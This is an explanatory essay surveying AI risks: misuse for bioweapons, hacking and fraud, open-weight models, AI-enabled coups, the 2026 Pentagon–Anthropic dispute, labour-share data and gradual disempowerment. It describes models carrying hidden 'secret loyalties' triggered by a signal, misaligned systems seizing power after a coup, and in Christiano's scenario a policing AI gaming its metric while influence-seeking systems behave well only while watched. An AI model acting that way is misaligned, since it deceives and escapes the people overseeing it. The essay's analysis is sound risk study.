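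*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week study in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Participants with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

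The results are compatible if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. In one virology exercise in Zhang and colleagues' study, every participant received the key scientific paper, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it. This fits the explanation, because the AI group's advantage elsewhere may have come partly from finding the right source. However, errors in running the exercise make it weak evidence.

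The laboratory trial does not prove that AI gives no help. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Both groups had so few successes that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect too modest for a trial of this size to detect might still matter. In the invented example above, 1.4 times as many capable attackers would raise the yearly risk from 2% to 2.8%, and 2.62 times as many would raise it to about 5%.

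The trial may also overstate the risk, because participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an actual attacker would have serious difficulty obtaining. But nearly all of them were beginners using models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, so the risk could instead be higher than the trial suggests. Hong and colleagues suspect that trained people get more out of AI because they can tell when an answer is wrong. A disaffected biologist may therefore be a greater worry than a complete novice, but neither study tested such a person.

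In 2025 several developers released models with extra filters because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Specialised biological AI tools have far less protection. The Safety Report cites a survey of 375 of them in which only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones.

### Fraud and political manipulation

AI makes it easy to imitate a person. In one study that the Safety Report cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The report says AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. It gives no reliable total for the losses, partly because many victims are too embarrassed to report them.

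Political manipulation with AI works well in experiments. In one with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 percentage points, and real covert propaganda by 23. There is much less evidence of it outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own systems found little sign that people had shared the material widely. AI-generated content also makes up only about 1% of what social media platforms flag as misleading, although that figure includes only content that somebody recognised as AI-generated.

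Current evidence gives more reason to worry about AI-assisted fraud than about rigged elections, even though the technology is much the same. Distribution probably explains much of the difference. A propagandist has to reach millions of people who also hear from the other side, and AI does little to make that easier, whereas a swindler has to convince only one frightened parent on the telephone.

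Warnings help only a little. In one experiment, labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that participants identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%.

### Knowledge as a bottleneck, and the gains to defenders

The main objection to the misuse threat model is that a lack of knowledge seldom holds attackers back and that defenders get the same tools. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of 111 American national security professionals, some respondents insisted that production and dissemination remain the true bottleneck for biological weapons.

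Hong and colleagues' trial supports them, at least for beginners. The objection is much weaker for hacking, where the weapon is code and someone who knows how to carry out an attack doesn't need a laboratory to do it. Fraud never required rare knowledge, but it did require people to write the messages and make the calls, and AI can now do that work.

Defenders have gained most in software. Garrity argues that, for now, giving them advanced models is more likely to strengthen programs than to help attackers find flaws first, and the low rate of exploitation supports his view. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a repair, which shows them how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Users then have to install the repair before attackers exploit the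 flaw, and a small hospital with one technician is likely to be too late. Defenders also need tools that work reliably in critical systems, while attackers can tolerate many failures.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 81% of respondents thought AI was very likely to improve every kind of cyber defence, yet 57% expected the balance to tilt towards attackers. On biological and chemical weapons, 52% said AI favoured offence and only 12% thought defence would keep pace. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but there is good reason to expect defence to be slower in biology than in software, because vaccines and better ventilation take years to arrive.

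Some defences work regardless of what AI can do. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which would obstruct even an attacker who had all the necessary knowledge.

### Open-weight models

Many safeguards against misuse depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can filter requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Users can then remove the safeguards and run the model offline, unmonitored by the developer, who cannot recall downloaded copies.

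Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The filters on a closed model may therefore keep criminals from getting a given ability for only about half a year. That delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to fix the vulnerabilities the new model can find.

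In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Safeguards on the previous model, the open-weight Kimi K3, had not stopped it from attempting attacks in the British and American government tests. Removing the material should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model what it had never learned.

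Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill from a model it sells for writing software.

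DeepSeek's score further limits the benefit, because a criminal who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead. One company's restraint therefore does little unless the makers of the other leading open models do the same.

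## Concentration of power in companies and governments

Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent, but they also keep a handful of companies from deciding who may use advanced AI. Researchers who worry about concentration of power see that as a benefit. In their threat model, AI systems work as their owners intend, which leaves hardly anyone able to check the owners' power. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Queensland survey, calls this "power centralization".

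Size alone does not amount to this threat. A company with most of a market still has to obey the courts, and a government with a huge majority still has to face the next election. The worry is that AI would let them escape such checks, which could happen in three ways:

- A technology company comes to control a market and steer research and public debate, possibly without breaking any law.
- A company, or a faction of officials, uses AI to seize the state.
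- A government that gained power legitimately uses AI to make itself impossible to remove.

A safeguard against one of these threats can make another more likely. If the state takes over the AI companies, their executives can no longer use the technology against it, but whoever is governing then has everything they need to entrench themselves.

### From computing costs to political control

The cost of training an advanced model is the same however many customers the developer has. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers spends $100 per customer, and a rival with 10 million spends $1,000. The rival has to charge more or spend less on its next model. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts. The panel's two leading emerging issues were AI's physical infrastructure, such as chips and data centres,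 and the power of a few major companies.

A lead can then reinforce itself, because the best model attracts customers, who bring money and data for the next one. The strength of this effect depends on what extra spending buys. Suppose two developers have 60% and 40% of the customers, and each spends the same share of its income on its next model. If customers then divide in proportion to spending, the market stays at 60 and 40. If they strongly favor the better model and divide in proportion to the square of spending, the leader's share grows to 69%, 84% and 96% over three generations. If extra spending brings diminishing returns and customers divide in proportion to the square root of spending, the leader's share falls to 55%, 53% and 51%.

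Much of the disagreement about corporate power is about which of these cases describes the AI market. Automated AI research would favour the leading company, whose model would help build its own successor. That company could also keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one.

Whoever controls the models also gains control over information. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that very large models give a few companies both financial power and the ability to shape debate, and that AI research was rapidly becoming private at the time of their survey. A university that cannot afford to train such a model must study one that a company lets it use, so the company influences which questions researchers can ask. The company may also decide what they can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Members of the public who get their news from an AI assistant similarly depend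 on its developer.

Rulers have always needed workers to produce, officials to administer and soldiers to enforce, and any of these people can refuse. Replacing them with AI systems that always obey would weaken this check on power. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if ten officers all obey, and each independently obeys with a probability of 70%. The chance that all ten obey is under 3% (0.7¹⁰). If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, only two officers could still refuse, and the order's chance of success rises to 49% (0.7²).

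Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and all ten may be willing to obey a popular leader. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. But copies of the same model would tend to refuse or obey together, so the outcome would depend on how one developer trained the model instead of on ten officers' decisions.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

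Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned this idea into a full threat model in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Davidson describes three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build an AI-controlled force of its own, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. All three depend on roughly the same premises:

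1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of seizing and keeping power.
2. Armies, governments and companies let AI do that work in place of people.
3. A small group can make the AI systems obey it, whatever the law says.
4. Nobody else notices in time, or nobody who notices is strong enough to stop it.

If seizing power requires physical force, a private group using AI could try to subvert an existing army. This would take much less than building its own, which would need factories, land and fuel that are hard to hide. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past military coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. AI could also plausibly become good at planning, hacking and deceiving the rest of the army before it could run an arms industry.

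Armies may be slow to replace people with AI, because bureaucracies change slowly and generals have good reasons to keep human officers, including the fear of a coup against themselves. But rivals create pressure to automate, since an army whose drones wait for a person's approval may lose to one whose drones act in seconds. Plotters would not need the whole army to be automated if AI controlled communications and the forces around the capital. This premise is still far from true of any army, and it is the one that lawmakers can influence most directly, for example by requiring human officers at certain points in the chain of command.

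A small group could openly take control of AI systems if a head of state ordered the systems to obey him. It could also take control covertly through a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition, inserted during development, to serve a particular person or group. A model with a secret loyalty might behave impeccably for years and then act for its developer when it receives a signal. Sceptics reply that engineers would reveal the plan and that buyers would test the model. The first objection weakens as AI takes over the engineering, because fewer people have to keep the secret. Tests help, but a tester may have to find one trigger among countless possible ones.

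Another objection draws on research on loss of control. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plot succeeds only if the AI hands power back to the person who gave the order, which would mean that alignment had worked. The commenter thinks that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. If this is right, some attempted human takeovers would end as machine takeovers, and safeguards against coups would reduce both risks.

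A coup becomes much harder if several developers have similar models, because the plotters' opponents will have similar tools. This depends on the size of the lead, which matters more when progress is faster. If AI research runs at twice its earlier pace, a six-month lead amounts to a year of progress at the old pace. It also depends on who has access, since a parliament or court without capable AI gains little from a rival company having it.

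Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the evidence consists of past coups and reasoning about future systems. The argument is still useful because it identifies safeguards that would be easy to adopt early. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, and prohibiting help with coups in both the models' instructions and government contracts.

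### Competition, antitrust law and the power of states

Several companies sell advanced models, and customers can leave one that overcharges or mistreats them. If open-weight models are as close behind in other abilities as they are in hacking, a closed developer leads them by only about half a year, which is a weak basis for holding power over anyone. This looks more like the market where extra spending has diminishing returns than the one where the leader ends up with 96%.

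Groups with the same model can still differ in power, because a company with a million suitable chips can run about a thousand times as many copies as a group with a thousand. Open-weight models therefore protect a business against a monopolist's prices better than they protect a citizen against a state or company with far more computing power. This protection also depends on developers continuing to publish such models.

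Antitrust law gives governments a way to break up or restrain dominant companies, but it is slow. In October 2020 the US government sued Google over its dominance in internet search, and in August 2024 the court ruled that Google had broken the law. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. Antitrust law deals with harm to competition, so it does little about a company that competes fairly but still has great influence over what people read. It also needs a government willing to enforce it.

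The best reason to doubt that a company could take over a state is that states can coerce companies. Data centres are large, need electricity and stand on some state's territory, and executives can be imprisoned. But this doesn't reassure people who mainly fear the government. Competition between companies doesn't reassure them either, because if one company refuses to help a government watch its citizens, another can take the contract.

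### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

This stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) fought Anthropic over who may restrict the military's use of a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

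In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe products out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to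 stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The Pentagon then applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label applied under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that court's reasoning.

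| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27 | September 25 |
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
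| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | The judge set the label aside | The judges upheld the label, 2–1 |

The rulings are partly compatible because they applied different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but held that under the 2018 law the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin thought the claim of a security risk was a pretext, partly because a Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals judges accepted that the contract term was the reason. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026),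 they also wrote that balancing the competing risks is up to the President and the Secretary of War.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, not a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

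The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

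This dispute offers little evidence that AI companies already dictate to governments. Anthropic's restrictions were only written terms. Judge Lin found that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures it challenged in California could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

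The government kept talking to Anthropic after calling it a threat. By April, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports in the court record. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes sense only if Claude was hard to do without. A developer well ahead of its rivals would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had.

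The government's lawyers also raised something close to a secret loyalty when they argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude. Judge Lin saw no evidence that it would, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The appeals judges took the general problem seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The judges noted in their ruling that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. If that is a concern, changing suppliers does not remove it, because the next developer trains its models too.

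The case for the government is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, says that a company may decline the government's business but should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument about ordinary purchasing. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

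It is a much weaker argument for the label, which goes beyond choosing another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's complaint that businesses now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity. If the ruling stands, competition between developers will probably weaken the check on the government, since each developer knows that it could lose far more than a single contract by refusing and that a rival may accept.

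None of this shows that the government was entrenching itself. The court record contains no plan to put Americans under mass surveillance, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. The government also obeyed Judge Lin's earlier temporary order against it for more than five months. But the dispute does show how much depends on what "lawful" means. If existing law permits surveillance that only AI makes possible, a company's contract is a fragile safeguard against it. An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

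### Slow change that is hard to reverse

Concentration of power seldom looks like a catastrophe while it is happening, because most steps are ordinary. An agency signs a contract, a developer buys a competitor, or an office does not replace clerks who retire. A ministry that handed 5% of its original jobs to AI every year would have no human staff after twenty years, yet no single year's change would make the news. Some steps would also bring benefits, such as cheaper services and faster decisions, and anyone who objected to one of them would sound unreasonable.

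Concentration of power may not kill anyone, which makes its harm hard to compare with other harms. Saeri and colleagues placed authoritarian lock-in, meaning authoritarian rule that people can no longer undo, on the same level of their severity scale as a million deaths. They acknowledge that it might belong nearer to 100 million.

Concentration of power through AI is difficult to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it lose their leverage. Strikes and mutinies work when employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. Dictators have also grown old and quarrelled with their generals, whereas an AI system could remain obedient as it passed from one ruler to the next. One expert in the Queensland survey, quoted on MIT's page, called power centralization perhaps the most persistent risk, since those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

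Such an arrangement might not be permanent. Monopolies and police states that seemed unshakable have collapsed, often because of a new technology or a war that nobody had planned for. An AI-run state would still depend on chips, power stations and probably foreign suppliers. But a regime can take generations to collapse, so it is better to preserve ways of reversing a concentration of power than to wait for it to fail.

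Those means still existed in 2026. When the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems in March, after about two years of use, it allowed 180 days to do so. It could buy other models, and it had people who could do the work in the meantime. A ministry that had run without human staff for twenty years would probably have no one who could do the work or remembered how to train others to do it.

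## Social disruption and the gradual loss of human influence

A ministry might also replace its staff because AI is cheaper, without anyone planning to entrench a government or a company. Any resulting harm would be social disruption, which can happen without an attacker or an AI that acts against its instructions. Researchers seldom have an incident to investigate, because every user may have acted sensibly. They have to look for the harm in wages, beliefs and habits, which many things besides AI also influence.

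### Jobs and wages

In the third quarter of 2026, workers at American businesses outside farming received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This labour share was the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income in the economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year with that share below half since records began in 1929.

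Pay can rise while labour's share of output falls. If a worker produces $100 of goods an hour and earns $53, her share is 53%. If her output then rises to $105 and her pay to $54, she is better off, but her share falls to 51.4%. Something similar happened in the year to the third quarter, when output per hour rose 2.4% and inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose 0.7%.

Most of the fall in US workers' share of national income happened before today's AI existed, so these figures do not show that AI is the cause. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists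 weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

Part of the fall in labour's share may reflect changes in how businesses record their income. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) notes that economists disagree about how much. If the owner of a company takes $50,000 of her earnings as profit instead of salary, labour's share can fall even though nobody's work has changed.

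If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks the recent gains predate AI. The latest annual figure is also uncertain. It was revised to 2.4% from the 2.1% reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and that revision is three times the gap between recent growth and the post-war average.

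AI could also have lowered labour's share of income without replacing any workers, for example if building data centres brought chipmakers large profits.

Studies that compare workers more and less exposed to AI are better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, studied 25,000 Danish workers. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects above 1%.

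The findings are compatible if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while leaving existing staff alone. But both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026.

Forecasts cover a much wider range. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (February 2026), Barr described the job market as stabilising and set out three scenarios for AI. *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one includes a huge population of "unemployable" workers. By July, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr thought it possible that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit most. In early December, weekly claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in decades, so the worst scenario had not begun.

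Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in the Queensland survey put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment by 2030 above 10%, even with practical precautions. However, the survey's threshold for catastrophe is $100 billion, only about 0.3% of a year's American output, so a mild recession could qualify.

### False information and the loss of shared facts

AI can mislead people even when nobody is using it to spread propaganda. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. The study measured the quality of answers in 2025, but not what users came to believe.

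Errors in an AI assistant's private answers are harder to correct than errors in a newspaper. If one reader in 10,000 knows enough about a subject to spot a mistake, a newspaper with a million readers has about 100 who could report it, and its correction can reach everyone who saw the original. An assistant writes a separate answer for each user, who is probably not an expert and may be the only person to read it.

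People may also stop believing things that are true. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines a future in which nobody can tell fabricated documents from authentic ones and even private messages are suspect. A politician could then dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

The experts in the Queensland survey ranked false information among the five most severe risks from AI over the next five years. The evidence that AI gives wrong answers is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people agree on fewer facts.

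### Dependence for judgement and company

Skills can fade when AI does part of the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

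If the AI is always available and finds more growths than doctors did, patients still benefit. The lost skill matters when the system fails, or when a doctor has to decide whether to overrule it. People may also stop learning a skill before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years has little reason to spend those ten years learning to read them.

The evidence on companionship from chatbots is more ambiguous. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

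AI researchers expect AI to cause some social harm. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them to select AI's negative effects on people's lives, reduced social interaction was their fourth most common choice, while the British public's fourth was worse customer service.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

None of these harms looks like a threat to humanity's existence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary AI progress could nevertheless become one, because it removes much of what makes institutions serve people. The argument runs as follows:

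1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they cannot run without people.
2. AI takes over more of the work and thinking, so institutions need people less and people find it harder to steer them.
3. Competition penalises companies and countries that keep people in charge.
4. As one institution drifts away from human interests, it pulls the others with it.
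5. People eventually cannot command resources or influence events, and may be unable to secure even basic necessities.

Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output. If wages dwindled and nothing replaced them, companies would do better by selling to one another and to AI systems with their own budgets.

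Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of American output has been stable at around 60% for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which has fallen by more than 13 percentage points since 1960. People did not lose control of the economy during that fall, so the argument that they could gradually lose influence depends on a much larger fall.

Culture has also depended on people, which limits how harmful a belief can become, because a sect that starves its members dies out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models, and unrelated models can now imitate Sydney after a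 few lines of prompting. The personality spread without anyone planning it, though it has done little damage.

Competition can push companies and governments to replace people even if no one wants to be rid of them. Suppose a haulage company would have a profit margin of 3% without human approval of its AI's decisions, and approval adds 4% to its costs. If its rivals drop human approval and prices stay the same, the company has to drop it too or lose money. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for AI. Governments face a similar choice when they fear that a rival state will automate first.

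Checks between institutions may not prevent this, because companies can influence both the governments that regulate them and the voters who choose those governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape public policy and attitudes. AI companies could use their profits to oppose rules that protect human jobs, and each success would bring more profit to spend on the next campaign.

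Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, which distinguishes it from loss of control through misalignment. It also differs from concentration of power, because eventually even the owners might not be in charge. Testing models before release would reveal little about this process. Chin expects much of the protection to come after release, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

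### A state funded by taxes on AI companies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government has less reason to look after its citizens if it does not depend on their taxes. In a hypothetical example, a country can spend $5 billion a year either on training workers, which would raise revenue from wage taxes by 8%, or on power stations for data centres, which would raise tax revenue from AI companies by 4%.

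| Yearly amounts | Today | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on AI companies | $25 billion | $190 billion |
| Extra tax from training workers | $8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Extra tax from power stations | $1 billion | $7.6 billion |

A finance minister who only wants to balance the budget will fund training for people today, because it pays for itself and power stations for AI do not. If the reverse is true in twenty years, she will stop funding training, even if she is as kind and honest as before.

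Citizens also lose bargaining power. A general strike that stopped all wages for a week would cost the government about $1.9 billion in wage taxes today but only $0.2 billion later. If the AI companies threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, they would put $2.5 billion in tax revenue at risk today and $19 billion later, nearly twice what all workers would then pay in a year.

The later government has $200 billion to spend instead of $125 billion, so it could give every citizen a generous income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would hardly depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden because solving the economic problem makes people more vulnerable to a political one.

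Some researchers compare a government funded by AI rather than by its people's work to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. However, Norway still taxes wages heavily and needs its people to work.

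### Sudden collapse and slow decline

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk helps separate gradual disempowerment from other routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes such a catastrophe. An accumulative risk consists of smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

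Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people are too divided to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Misuse of AI triggers the crisis, but social disruption makes it catastrophic, since a healthier society might have recovered from the same blackout.

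| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Many AI systems, possibly all working as intended |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through almost every part of society | Through particular sectors that weaken one another | Through competition and the links between economy, culture and state |
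| How it ends | Sudden catastrophe | A shock that a weakened society cannot survive | People lose their influence, perhaps without any collapse |

One objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread quickly, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because economies recovered.

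Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) combines a slow decline with a possible sudden end. In the slow part, AI makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and these gradually diverge from what people want. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 800, and it rewards a policing AI for reducing the number of reports. Preventing 100 burglaries would cut reports by about 80. Making the reporting form so tedious that a quarter of those 800 victims give up would cut them by 200. As in the boat race, the AI would score well without achieving the intended goal, but here the citizens may believe they are safer.

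People can correct a flawed measure while they still understand what is happening. Christiano worries that AI-run institutions will become too complex to understand, and that some will work by misleading the people they are supposed to serve. Even then, people could be getting richer, and experts could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

The sudden part of Christiano's scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. They could do well in training, because behaving well is their best way to gain influence while people are watching. If society came to depend on such systems, a war or a serious cyberattack might cause many of them to fail or turn against people at once. Christiano does not know how often training would produce them.

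His account relies on AI systems having goals that differ from what people want, so better alignment should help with both parts. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough.

### Would people really lose their influence?

Over two centuries of automation, people in industrial countries have become richer and gained the vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do, and AI may eventually do both.

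Wages could rise even if AI later makes human workers unnecessary. If AI does nine-tenths of each task, a worker who does the rest can complete ten times as many tasks, and her employer may well pay her more. Once AI does the last tenth too, the employer has no reason to pay her at all. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. This makes the argument hard to test early, since rising wages are as consistent with it as falling wages. The argument fails if enough valuable work remains that only people can do, or that customers want people to do.

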